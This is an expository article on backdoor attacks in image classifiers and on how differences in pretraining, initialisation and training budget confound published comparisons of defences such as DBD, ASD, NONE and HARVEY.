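# Controlling for pretraining and initialisation when comparing backdoor defences in neural networks

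## How backdoor defences are tested, and where pretraining and initialisation enter

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a neural network output a class chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network still classifies ordinary inputs correctly. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign classifier that classifies stop signs with a certain sticker on them as speed-limit signs. A backdoor defence is any procedure meant to prevent or remove such behaviour.

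Researchers mostly judge a defence by how accurate the network remains on ordinary inputs and how often the trigger still works. Both measures also depend on the parameter values at the start of training, how long training ran, and how the learning rate changed during it, and these choices may have nothing to do with the defence. Controlling for pretraining and initialisation means separating the effect of these choices from the effect of the defence.

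### Poisoning a training set

Attackers usually insert backdoors through the training data. People who train classifiers often use images from sources they cannot verify. In data poisoning, an attacker adds altered images to the training set, which requires no access to the training itself. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied this attack on face recognition, where the trigger could be a pair of reading glasses and the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data.

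The running example is a standard set-up, one of those used in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022). CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes (cats, dogs, ships and so on), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The attacker takes 2,500 of the training images, stamps a 2×2-pixel square on each, changes their labels to "cat", and passes the whole training set to the user, who trains a network on it in the normal way. The network learns what the ten classes look like from the untouched images, and learns from the stamped ones that a little square means "cat". Here "cat" is the target class and the poisoning rate is 5%. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate defences, gives 1% and 5% as the most common rates in the literature.

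In a dirty-label attack (Huang and colleagues say poison-label), the stamped photographs have plainly wrong labels, such as a ship labelled "cat". In a clean-label attack the labels are correct, so an attacker using the label "cat" stamps only photographs of cats. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, explain that this is difficult because the network can recognise the cat itself and has little need to rely on the square. They distort the photographs slightly before stamping them, so that a human still sees a cat but the network struggles to recognise it, and the square becomes the easier cue.

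Three dirty-label attacks are common in the literature. BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, is the running example, and it adds a fixed patch to an image and gives the image a false label. Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint trigger picture into the whole photograph, so that each pixel becomes (1 − λ) parts photograph and λ parts trigger. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and use a Hello Kitty picture. WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), bends the image by a small fixed warp that people rarely notice, rather than adding anything to it.

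For WaNet, Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who controls the entire training process, whereas Huang and colleagues re-implement the attack as plain data poisoning. Two papers can therefore report results "against WaNet" for networks with quite different training histories.

### The two numbers

Write *C* for the trained classifier, *x* for a test image, *y* for its true class, *G* for the operation that adds the trigger and *t* for the target class. Then

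$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[\,C(x) = y\,]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[\,C(G(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\,]$$

where both probabilities are simply shares of the test set.

Suppose the poisoned network classifies 9,400 of the 10,000 untouched test images correctly. Its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then stamps the square on the 9,000 test images that do not show cats, and the network calls 8,820 of them cats, which makes an attack success rate of 98%. After some defence the two counts are 9,200 and 90, so the figures are 92% and 1%. The defence has cut attack success by 97 points at a price of 2 points of clean accuracy. (These counts are invented, as are the other worked figures below.)

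The condition *y ≠ t* matters because a network with no backdoor also classifies a stamped cat as a cat. If the tester left the 1,000 cats in, that network would score close to 10%. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) also excludes the target class before computing the rate. Abad and colleagues define the rate more loosely, as backdoor activations over triggered inputs, so it helps to check the denominator before comparing figures between papers. Even with the target class excluded, a network with no backdoor scores slightly above zero because it mistakes some dogs for cats.

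A low attack success rate does not by itself show a good repair. A ruined network that answers "ship" to everything scores 0%. Clean accuracy exposes that case, and so does robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network still assigns to their true class. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, the main shared benchmark in this field, report all three, and they also fold the first two into one score, the defence effectiveness rate:

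$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

Each Δ is the value before the defence minus the value after it. The example above gives (0.97 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.975. Both drops are measured from the undefended network, the no-defence baseline, so anything odd about that network affects the score. Because of the max(0, ·) around the accuracy term, a defence that raises clean accuracy gets the same credit as one that leaves it unchanged.

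### Defences during and after training

In a training-time defence, the defender controls training and tries to produce a clean model directly from an untrusted dataset. In an earlier version of the benchmark paper, Wu and colleagues describe anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which relies on networks fitting poisoned images faster than clean ones. The defender treats images that the network fits unusually early as poisoned, then trains the network to unlearn them. Other training-time defences change the order of learning. For example, DBD, the method of Huang and colleagues, pretrains the network on the images alone before using any labels.

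A post-training defence starts with a finished model, called the victim model, and usually a small set of clean images; Wu and Wang's main experiments allow 500. The simplest such defence is fine-tuning, which trains the model a bit more on the clean images in the hope that the backdoor fades. Wu and Wang's own method instead prunes the model by looking for the neurons that do the most harm when slightly perturbed, on the theory that these contain the backdoor, and switching them off.

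A post-training defence is applied to a victim model whose starting point, training length and schedule someone else has already chosen. The designer of a training-time defence makes all of these choices afresh, and may choose differently from whoever trained the no-defence baseline.

### How a network gets its weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The ResNet-18 that most of these papers use has about 11 million. Training feeds the network small batches of images, computes a loss that is large when the predictions are wrong, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Each update is called a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

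The starting weights are the values the weights have before the first nudge. They may be random, in which case the network can tell nothing from anything. Or they may be pretrained, left over from earlier training on other data or another task. Gu and colleagues explain the attraction: the filters that a network learns on one image task, edge detectors for example, are useful on most others, so a few hours of further training can replace weeks of it. (They go on to show that this is also a security hole, since the pretrained weights may carry a backdoor of their own.)

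In supervised learning, the ordinary kind, the network is trained on images that all have labels. Self-supervised learning uses no labels and instead trains the network on a task built from the images themselves. In SimCLR, the version that Huang and colleagues use, the network receives two copies of each photograph, distorted by cropping, recolouring and blurring. It learns to produce similar representations for the two copies and dissimilar ones for different photographs. Semi-supervised learning uses labels for only some of the images.

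Almost everyone changes the learning rate during training. Huang and colleagues train their ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs with a step schedule that sets the rate to 0.1 at first, 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150. A cosine schedule lowers the rate smoothly, following half a cosine wave from the initial rate down to about zero. Lowering the rate towards the end of training is called annealing. With large steps the weights keep jumping around a good solution, and smaller steps let them settle into it, which usually raises final accuracy.

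The training budget is the total amount of training, and two methods with the same budget in one unit can have very different budgets in another. To study what self-supervised learning does to poisoned images, Huang and colleagues run it for 1,000 epochs, five times the 200 they use for supervised training. But the self-supervised run uses batches of 512 images and the supervised run uses batches of 128, so the self-supervised run takes only about a quarter more gradient steps (roughly 98,000 against 78,000).

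Finally, the random seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws, such as the random starting weights, the order of the images and the choice of which ones to poison. With a different seed, the same recipe gives a slightly different network with slightly different scores, which is why Wu and Wang average over five seeds. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out in *TARE* that sharing a seed between two runs fixes the recipe, the schedule and the data order, but not the resulting network. Once the two runs differ in even a few images, their weights drift apart.

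### What a comparison table leaves out

Here is an invented comparison of the kind that raises the problem.

| | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Starting weights | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.0% | 98% | random | 100 | constant |
| Defence X | 92.5% | 1% | self-supervised | 300 | annealed |

The two rows differ in the protective step and in three other respects. Those three are confounds, meaning differences between the compared methods, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Papers normally print the first two columns of figures in the main table and leave the other three to the text or an appendix. A reader who has only the first two will credit Defence X with removing the backdoor without harming the network, and perhaps even with improving it. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark because differences in settings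 like these had led to unfair comparisons, and Abad and colleagues made much the same complaint about the literature a year later.

The confusion can be written down exactly. Let *Q*(*m*, *s*, *b*) be the clean accuracy that method *m* reaches from starting weights *s* with training budget and schedule *b*, and let ∅ stand for no defence. The table gives the difference between Defence X with its own start and budget (*s*₁, *b*₁) and the baseline with another (*s*₀, *b*₀). That difference splits into two parts:

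$$Q(X, s_1, b_1) - Q(\varnothing, s_0, b_0) = \underbrace{[Q(X, s_1, b_1) - Q(\varnothing, s_1, b_1)]}_{\text{the protective step}} + \underbrace{[Q(\varnothing, s_1, b_1) - Q(\varnothing, s_0, b_0)]}_{\text{start and budget}}$$

The missing quantity is *Q*(∅, *s*₁, *b*₁), the value of *Q* for an undefended network with Defence X's starting point and budget. Without it, we can't determine the size of either bracketed term. The same identity holds for attack success rate.

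Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a complete pipeline to deploy needs the left-hand side, which includes the effect of pretraining, but someone judging whether the protective step works, or whether to add it to a different pipeline, needs the first bracket. The two brackets are hard to separate when the pretraining is itself meant to protect, as in DBD, because the second bracket then includes both part of the defence's effect and a gain that any network would have had from the same pretraining.

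The effect of the starting weights is easiest to see in clean accuracy. Pretrained weights give a network useful features from the start, so it will often finish more accurate, whether or not the training data is poisoned. Suppose a defence's protective step lowers accuracy by 2 points and pretraining raises it by 1.5. If only the defended network is pretrained, the comparison will show a drop of just half a point. Extra training epochs can hide a drop in the same way. The amount hidden will vary, because a randomly initialised network may catch up with a pretrained one if it has plenty of labelled images and trains for long enough.

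Starting weights can also change how readily the network learns the trigger, though the direction is less obvious. Turner and colleagues' argument about clean-label attacks suggests that good features protect against them. If the network can already recognise the cat, the stamped photograph produces little loss, so there is little pressure to learn the square. For a dirty-label attack, good features seem to have the opposite effect. A network that can already recognise ships will have a large loss on a stamped ship labelled "cat", and only the square distinguishes this ship from those with correct labels. A pretrained start might therefore lower the success of one attack and raise that of another before any defence has acted. If the pretraining uses no labels, the network cannot tie the square to "cat" at that stage. If Defence X pretrains and the baseline does not, all of these effects will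 be counted as effects of the defence.

An under-trained baseline also distorts the comparison. Xu and colleagues explain how this happens with post-training defences. Many of these involve further training with their own learning-rate schedule, and some bring a network to roughly the same accuracy, *L*, wherever it began. The reported accuracy loss is the victim's accuracy minus *L*, so it rises and falls one for one with the victim's accuracy. If *L* is 93%, a properly annealed victim at 94% loses 1 point. A victim whose learning rate was never lowered might be at 91%, and the same defence would then show a gain of 2 points. That gain comes entirely from finishing the victim's training, not from removing a backdoor. The defence effectiveness rate then clips the gain to zero, so the defence appears to cause no loss of accuracy. A clean twin, which is a model trained by the same recipe without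 effective poison and then put through the same defence, can show how much of a reported loss or gain would have appeared anyway.

When several post-training defences repair the same victim model, its original accuracy does not affect their ranking, as Xu and colleagues note. It does affect claims that a defence does not reduce accuracy, and comparisons between attacks whose victim models were trained on different schedules. Training-time defences do not share a victim model, so differences in starting weights and training budgets can change their ranking as well.

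## Published comparisons between defences with unequal training

DBD (decoupling-based backdoor defence), by Huang and colleagues, is a real defence that resembles the invented Defence X. It begins with self-supervised pretraining, trains for longer than the undefended network listed beside it, and is more accurate than that network on one dataset. Three later papers each compare a new defence with DBD, and in two of them DBD's pretraining is ten times as long as in the original paper.

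### The three stages of DBD

Huang and colleagues attribute the backdoor to ordinary training, in which a network learns its features and its labels together. When they plotted the internal representations of a normally trained network, the poisoned images formed their own cluster. DBD therefore splits the network into a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a last layer, which turns features into a class, and at first trains the two separately.

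In the first stage the defender discards every label and trains the backbone with SimCLR on all the images, poisoned ones included. From a batch of *N* photographs, SimCLR makes 2*N* distorted copies. If *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ are the representations of two copies of the same photograph, the loss for that pair, called NT-Xent, is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

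Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and the temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. In a batch of 512 photographs, the loss compares each copy with its partner and with 1,022 others. Because training uses no labels and the distortions damage the little square, the backbone places a stamped photograph of a ship near those of other ships.

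The defender then freezes the backbone and trains only the last layer for 10 epochs on all the images with their given labels. A stamped ship has the features of a ship but the label "cat", so the last layer fits it badly and its loss is high. ABL instead looks for unusually low losses, because it trains the whole network, which can learn the square.

To widen the gap, Huang and colleagues use symmetric cross-entropy, a loss from research on mislabelled data:

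$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SCE}} = -\alpha \sum_k q_k \log p_k \;-\; \beta \sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

The *p*ₖ are the predicted probabilities, and *q*ₖ is 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. The first sum is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second is cross-entropy with prediction and label swapped. DBD weights them with α = 0.1 and β = 1. Since log 0 is undefined, a small constant ε replaces the zeros in *q*. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) show in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that the second sum then reduces to *C*(1 − *p*ᵧ), where *y* is the given label and *C* = −log ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, *C* is about 11.5. Suppose the last layer gives the label "cat" a probability of 90% for a correctly labelled cat and 2% for a stamped ship labelled as a cat. The losses are then about 1.2 for the cat and 11.7 for the ship.

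The defender sorts the training set by this loss and keeps the labels of the half with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, this half contains 25,000 images. Huang and colleagues found that 8 of them were poisoned under the BadNets attack, 6 under Blended and 38 under WaNet. The other 25,000 images stay in the training set without their labels.

In the third stage, the semi-supervised method MixMatch trains the whole network on both halves. MixMatch gives each unlabelled image a guessed label based on the network's current predictions, and blends random pairs of images and their labels. It minimises cross-entropy on the labelled part plus a weighted squared distance between the network's predictions and the guessed labels on the unlabelled part. After every epoch the defender sorts the images again, so an image can regain or lose its label.

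DBD needs no clean images, which sets it apart from most post-training defences. What it does need is a lot of training.

### What the training costs

On CIFAR-10, DBD trains for 300 epochs (100 of SimCLR, 10 of last-layer training and 190 of MixMatch), while the undefended network trains for 200. Huang and colleagues also test on a 30-class subset of ImageNet with 38,939 training images, where DBD trains for 190 epochs (100, 10 and 80 for the same three stages) and the undefended network trains for 90.

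Epochs of different kinds differ in price. By the same authors' estimate, SimCLR costs roughly 4 times as much as standard supervised learning, last-layer training 0.6 times and MixMatch 2 times. If these multiples apply per epoch, the totals in supervised-epoch equivalents are

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad 4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 10 + 2 \times 190 = 786 \quad \text{against } 200$$

$$\text{ImageNet subset:}\quad 4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 10 + 2 \times 80 = 566 \quad \text{against } 90$$

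So DBD gets 3.9 times the undefended network's computation on the first dataset and 6.3 times on the second. This assumes the multiples are per epoch, which Huang and colleagues do not say outright. Otherwise, ten epochs on the last layer alone would take 60% of the computation of a full 200-epoch run, which is implausible.

Timings from a later paper allow a rough check of the figures of 786 and 566. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) list the seconds that each stage of DBD and ABL took on their machines. ABL's main stage is plain supervised training, at about 35 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 and 42 on a similar ImageNet subset. Measured in these supervised epochs, a 100 + 10 + 190 run of DBD takes about 520 on CIFAR-10, and a 100 + 10 + 80 run takes about 1,340 on ImageNet. The individual multiples fit poorly. A SimCLR epoch took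 about four times as long as a supervised one on ImageNet, as predicted, but slightly less time than a supervised one on CIFAR-10. A MixMatch epoch on ImageNet took eleven times as long as a supervised one. The two figures are therefore loose estimates, but by both the estimates and the timings, DBD receives several times the undefended network's training, and the imbalance is larger on ImageNet.

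### A defended network that beats the undefended one

The clean accuracies below come from the main results of Huang and colleagues. The last column is DBD's accuracy minus that of the undefended network.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | DBD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.92 | 92.41 | −2.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 94.14 | 92.18 | −1.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.29 | 91.20 | −3.09 |
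| ImageNet subset | BadNets | 80.23 | 80.99 | +0.76 |
| ImageNet subset | Blended | 82.07 | 81.63 | −0.44 |
| ImageNet subset | WaNet | 80.98 | 82.05 | +1.07 |

The paper's text reports a loss below 2% against dirty-label attacks, but on CIFAR-10 this is true only for Blended, and only just. The loss is larger still against the clean-label attack, at 5.2 points with the weaker image distortion and 3.4 with the stronger one. Attack success falls from 90% or more to below 2% in every case.

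The two gains on ImageNet are odd, because DBD discards half the labels, which should make a classifier worse or at best leave it unchanged. Something else in the pipeline must have compensated, and the extra training is an obvious candidate. It would also explain why the gains appear on ImageNet and not on CIFAR-10, since a network that has had less labelled training has more to gain from a pretrained start. The undefended ImageNet network takes only about 13,700 gradient steps, against 78,000 on CIFAR-10, and sees about 1,300 photographs per class instead of 5,000.

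That argument is suggestive, but there are at least two other explanations, one of which is chance. The ImageNet test set has 1,500 images, so the gains amount to 11 and 16 images. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for each network is about 1 point, roughly the size of the gains.

The other explanation is that poison can lower the accuracy of the undefended network, in which case a good defence should beat it. The false labels of a dirty-label attack cause the damage, and a defence that ignores them removes it. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary training reached 58.4% accuracy on clean data and about 57.0% on average on poisoned data. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 0.1 points. Their defence, whose final network gets 100 epochs of plain supervised training and no pretraining, beat the undefended network by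 0.8 points on Tiny-ImageNet under BadNets, so a gain of that size can appear without any head start. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to measure the missing *Q*(∅, *s*₁, *b*₁) by training an undefended network from DBD's pretrained weights with DBD's budget.

The accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 need the same caution. If DBD's extra training also raised its accuracy there, then its protective steps reduced accuracy by more than the 2 to 3 points in the table.

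The defences compared with DBD in the same paper also differed in their training. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and neural attention distillation (NAD), repair the trained, undefended network with a clean sample equal to 5% of the training data. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it, while NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses it as a teacher. A third, DPSGD, trains from scratch but clips every gradient and adds random noise, so that no small group of images can have much influence. Huang and colleagues report that DBD's clean accuracy is more than 20 points above DPSGD's. But with the noise set to zero, their version of DPSGD still reached only 56% on ImageNet under BadNets, against 80% for the undefended network. Most of that deficit comes from the clipping or from the way this version trains, not from the noise.

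### How later papers trained DBD

The three later papers each propose a training-time defence of their own.

*Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) presents NONE, which looks for neurons active on nearly every input. It uses these neurons to identify suspicious images, removes those images, resets the neurons and continues training.

ASD, from Gao and colleagues, divides the training images into a clean pool with labels and a polluted pool without labels. MixMatch trains the network on both pools. The clean pool starts with ten known clean images per class and grows as ASD adds images with low loss. To choose images in the last 30 of its 120 epochs, ASD instead trains a temporary copy of the network on all the images for one epoch and adds those whose loss fell least, because a network learns poisoned images quickly and hard clean ones slowly.

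HARVEY, from Zhao and Wressnegger, deliberately trains a strongly backdoored network, uses it to recognise the poisoned images, and trains a fresh network on the rest.

The training conditions on CIFAR-10 were as follows. "SimCLR" means that the network had self-supervised weights before it saw any labels.

| Paper | Network | Starting weights | Epochs | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No defence | random | 200 | 0 |
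| | DBD | SimCLR | 100 + 10 + 190 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | No defence | random | 100 | 0 |
| | NONE | random | 100 | 0 |
| | DBD | SimCLR | not stated | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues | No defence | random | 200 | 0 |
| | ASD | random | 120 | 100 |
| | DBD | SimCLR | 1,000 + 10 + 200 | 0 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | No defence | random | not stated | 0 |
| | HARVEY | random | 20, then 20 short rounds, then 100 | 0 |
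| | DBD | SimCLR | 1,000 + 10 + not stated | 0 |

Both Gao and colleagues and Zhao and Wressnegger write that they follow DBD's original settings, but they give its pretraining as 1,000 epochs instead of the original 100. Huang and colleagues ran SimCLR for 1,000 epochs to make their plots of poisoned images, but used 100 for the defence itself to save computation. They state this change in a later appendix, which otherwise refers back to the settings for the plots. This may be why both papers give the larger number.

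The difference matters most for claims about speed. Gao and colleagues report 45,850 seconds for DBD on CIFAR-10 and 9,990 for ASD, which makes ASD 4.6 times as fast. On ImageNet it is 8.3 times as fast. If time grows in proportion to epochs, scaling their stage times to the original epoch counts gives DBD about 18,100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 56,400 on ImageNet. ASD would then be only 1.8 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 times as fast on ImageNet.

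Zhao and Wressnegger measured 19.25 hours for DBD on CIFAR-10, 0.95 for HARVEY and 0.52 for ordinary training, so DBD took 37 times as long as ordinary training. They do not give the number of epochs in the ordinary run, but it was probably about 100, because HARVEY's final 100 epochs took 0.42 hours on a somewhat smaller set of images. If so, the multiples from the DBD paper predict a factor of 44 with 1,000 epochs of pretraining and 8 with 100. The measured factor of 37 is much closer to 44, which confirms that they ran DBD with 1,000 epochs of pretraining. With 100, DBD would have taken perhaps three and a half hours, still more than three times as long as HARVEY.

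The paper by Wang and colleagues does not give the number of pretraining epochs used for DBD, so it has to be estimated from running times. On average, DBD took 18,988 seconds and NONE took 3,150, while 100 epochs of ordinary training took 2,898. DBD therefore took 6.6 times as long as ordinary training, close to the factor of 8 expected for the version of DBD with shorter pretraining. Wang and colleagues thus seem to have used about 100 epochs of pretraining, and NONE's sixfold speed advantage over DBD is probably fair for the hardware they used.

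Much of DBD's remaining training may also be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues added their one-epoch test after the first 10 epochs of DBD's third stage and cut that stage from 190 epochs to 25. Clean accuracy stayed above 91% and attack success below 4%. Comparisons that use DBD's published training length therefore reflect one particular schedule, which is probably longer than necessary.

### Ten times the pretraining, about the same accuracy

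If pretraining were raising DBD's clean accuracy, the 1,000-epoch versions might score higher than the original. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second. For the clean-label attack, the figures from Huang and colleagues are for the weaker image distortion, which the two 1,000-epoch papers also use.

| Paper | SimCLR epochs | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Clean-label |
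|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 100 | 92.4 / 1.0 | 92.2 / 1.7 | 91.2 / 0.4 | 89.7 / 0.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | about 100 (from timing) | 91.2 / 1.3 | 92.0 / 2.0 | 91.0 / 1.0 | 91.1 / 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | 1,000 | 92.3 / 0.8 | 91.7 / 0.7 | 91.4 / 0.0 | 90.6 / 0.1 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | 1,000 | 93.2 / 14.7 | 90.3 / 99.9 | 93.0 / 15.3 | 93.0 / 100 |

The first and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because Gao and colleagues copied most of the attack settings from the DBD paper. For the three dirty-label attacks, the accuracies differ by at most half a point, and not always in the same direction. Ten times as much pretraining made no visible difference, although the first 100 epochs may still have helped if the benefit levels off early. These results suggest that the confusion over epochs had little effect on DBD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but greatly increased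 the computation it required.

In the fourth row, by contrast, clean accuracy is higher for three of the attacks, but the defence failed completely against two of them. A network that learns the labels of poisoned images can classify clean images accurately and still be backdoored, so those accuracies are not evidence that long pretraining helps. Zhao and Wressnegger do not discuss how pretraining affects clean accuracy, and they attribute HARVEY's advantage to better sorting of the images.

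Their DBD certainly went wrong in sorting the images. Under the Blended attack, 11.6% of the images in its trusted half were poisoned. The whole training set was 10% poisoned, so a random split would, on average, have put fewer poisoned images in that half. In the original run, the trusted half contained 6 poisoned images out of 25,000.

It is unclear why the two runs differ so much. Zhao and Wressnegger used a different target class and poisoned 10% of the images instead of 5%, or half of the target class instead of a quarter for the clean-label attack. But Huang and colleagues report that DBD still worked at poisoning rates of up to 20%. The long pretraining cannot fully explain the difference either, because Gao and colleagues used it too and got attack success below 1% for all four of these attacks on CIFAR-10. In their other tests, DBD failed against Blended on road signs and on ImageNet,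 and on CIFAR-10 against an attack that generates a separate trigger for each image. DBD's sorting step may be fragile. For Blended on CIFAR-10, attack success against DBD is 2% in two of these papers, 1% in a third and 100% in the fourth.

Zhao and Wressnegger repeated the CIFAR-10 tests on WRN16-1, a much smaller network. Despite its long self-supervised start, DBD averaged only 69% accuracy there, against 90% with no defence, 83% for ABL and 86% for CBD, which trains one backdoored network and then a second one to be as independent of it as possible. They attribute this to the network's low capacity. DBD had by far the largest training budget in that comparison and the lowest accuracy, so extra training does not always make a method look better.

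The length of training entered the comparison with CBD in another way. CBD's first network must learn the backdoor and little else, and the right number of epochs for this varies with the attack. Zhao and Wressnegger tried several and kept the run with the highest clean accuracy. A rule like that takes no account of attack success, so it can select a run in which the backdoor survives. With WRN16-1 under Blended, the CBD network they report has an attack success rate of 85%. Without the discarded runs, nobody can say whether another number of epochs would have stopped the attack at a small price in accuracy. (They tuned ABL by its best defensive performance and left DBD at what they took to be its defaults.)

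### Gains without a pretrained start

ASD is useful for judging DBD's gains on ImageNet because both methods use MixMatch, but only DBD pretrains with SimCLR. ASD starts from random weights. If pretraining caused DBD's gain over the undefended network, ASD should not show the same gain.

Across six attacks on an ImageNet subset, Gao and colleagues report average clean accuracies of 80.0% with no defence, 82.0% for DBD and 82.7% for ASD. ASD matched the undefended network under Blended and beat it under the other five attacks, by as much as 5 points under WaNet. They attribute this improvement to ASD learning from the poisoned images while ignoring their false labels.

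That may be part of the explanation, but the poisoned images make up only about 5% of the data, or less in the clean-label attack. MixMatch is also a stronger and longer training recipe than the plain one used for the undefended network. On ImageNet, ASD's 120 epochs took 27,030 seconds, about seven times the roughly 3,800 seconds that 90 supervised epochs would have taken at ABL's pace. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is only 1.4, and ASD finished 0.9 points below the undefended network. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but as with DBD, the gain over no defence appears where the defence has the larger training advantage.

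The undefended networks' clean accuracy on ImageNet also varies, from 78.2% to 82.5% depending on the attack, although the training recipe is the same each time. ABL uses neither SimCLR nor MixMatch and trains for about 95 epochs, yet under BadNets it beat the undefended network by 3.6 points. Its settings were the best found in a search. A baseline that varies this much will sometimes score below a defence that has no real advantage.

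So a gain of this kind does not require a pretrained start. DBD's own gain could come from SimCLR, MixMatch, its longer training or a weak baseline, and the published results do not show how much each contributed.

ASD has a different advantage in its 100 clean images, which DBD, NONE and HARVEY do not get. So few images can add little to accuracy directly, but ASD relies on them to sort the training data. With only ten, one per class, attack success under Blended and WaNet rose above 99%. Gao and colleagues also tried a version of ASD with no clean CIFAR-10 images. They used 100 ImageNet photographs for 10 epochs of semi-supervised pretraining, trained the last layer on the poisoned data for one epoch, and started ASD from the result. Attack success stayed below 4%, and clean accuracy ended between 92.1% and 92.9%, about one percentage point below standard ASD. The pretrained version was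 less accurate, but it also lacked the clean CIFAR-10 images, so this comparison is confounded as well.

### Comparisons with a shared start

NONE comes closest to a matched comparison with its own baseline. It and the undefended network both train for 100 epochs with the same batch size and no self-supervised pretraining. Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report average clean accuracies of 93.9% with no defence, 93.0% for NONE and 90.9% for DBD. The 0.9-point drop for NONE is roughly the effect of the defence itself, whereas the 3-point drop for DBD also reflects whatever SimCLR and MixMatch contributed.

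In their main comparisons, none of the four teams gives the undefended network a SimCLR start or gives every defence the same pretrained weights. A smaller test by Wang and colleagues comes closer to this. It uses the hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisoned images carry correct labels and no visible trigger. The attack targets transfer learning, where a user adapts an already trained network to a new task, in this case telling theatre curtains from plungers. The undefended network reached 93% clean accuracy and 82% attack success. NONE scored 91% and 4%, NAD 91% and 74%, and ABL 90% and 54%. Because the accuracies are so close, NONE's lead is in its lower attack success, and a better starting point is less likely to explain that lead than in the comparisons with DBD. However, the test covers only one pair of classes and one older network, AlexNet, and does not include DBD.

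## Ablations that remove or replace a defence's pretraining

An ablation can settle part of what the published comparisons leave open about DBD. Researchers rerun a method with one part removed or replaced, keep everything else, and attribute the change in the results to that part. Applied to pretraining, an ablation measures

$$Q(X, s_1, b) - Q(X, s_0, b)$$

which is the effect of the starting weights on the defended network. The quantity missing from the comparison tables, *Q*(∅, *s*₁, *b*₁), concerns an undefended network. The starting weights need not matter equally in the two cases. A defence that sorts images by their features probably depends on its start more than plain training does. So an ablation can show that a defence needs its pretraining, but not what the same pretraining would have done for a network with no defence. Removing a stage also shortens training, unless the researchers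 add the time back elsewhere.

### DBD without its self-supervised backbone

Huang and colleagues tested four altered versions of DBD on CIFAR-10. Their results for two attacks are below, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second.

| Version | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.92 / 100 | 94.14 / 98.25 |
| DBD with a supervised backbone instead of SimCLR | 93.66 / 100 | 93.47 / 99.93 |
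| Frozen SimCLR backbone, last layer trained with cross-entropy | 82.25 / 5.20 | 81.85 / 12.19 |
| Frozen SimCLR backbone, last layer trained with symmetric cross-entropy | 82.34 / 5.12 | 82.30 / 6.24 |
| Frozen SimCLR backbone, last layer then tuned on the trusted half | 78.94 / 4.02 | 78.78 / 3.70 |
| Full DBD | 92.41 / 0.96 | 92.18 / 1.73 |

With a supervised backbone, BadNets succeeds every time, just as it does with no defence. This version keeps DBD's sorting step and MixMatch, so neither can stop the attack when the features are bad. A backbone trained with labels has probably already learned to detect the trigger, a small square. The last layer then easily fits a ship image that carries the square and is labelled "cat", so the loss is low and the sorting step keeps the false label. Changing the backbone therefore breaks the sorting step too, and this version alone can't show whether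 the features protect the network directly or only by making the sorting step work.

The frozen SimCLR backbone with a plain last layer tests label-free features without DBD's filtering. The last layer trains on all 50,000 images, including the 2,500 stamped ones with false labels, yet attack success is only 5.20%. Some of that is probably ordinary error. The network misclassifies about 18% of clean images, and if those mistakes fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, it would label about 2% of clean non-cat images as cats, the target class. Label-free features thus provide most of the protection against BadNets before DBD filters anything.

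SimCLR features do not remove the trigger completely. Under Blended, attack success with the same set-up is 12.19%, although clean accuracy is about the same. Symmetric cross-entropy, which gives false labels less influence, reduces attack success to 6.24%. This suggests that the last layer had found some trace of the trigger in the features. Gao and colleagues point to the same weakness to explain why DBD failed against an attack with a separate trigger for each image. They note that training the last layer on the whole poisoned set can implant the backdoor.

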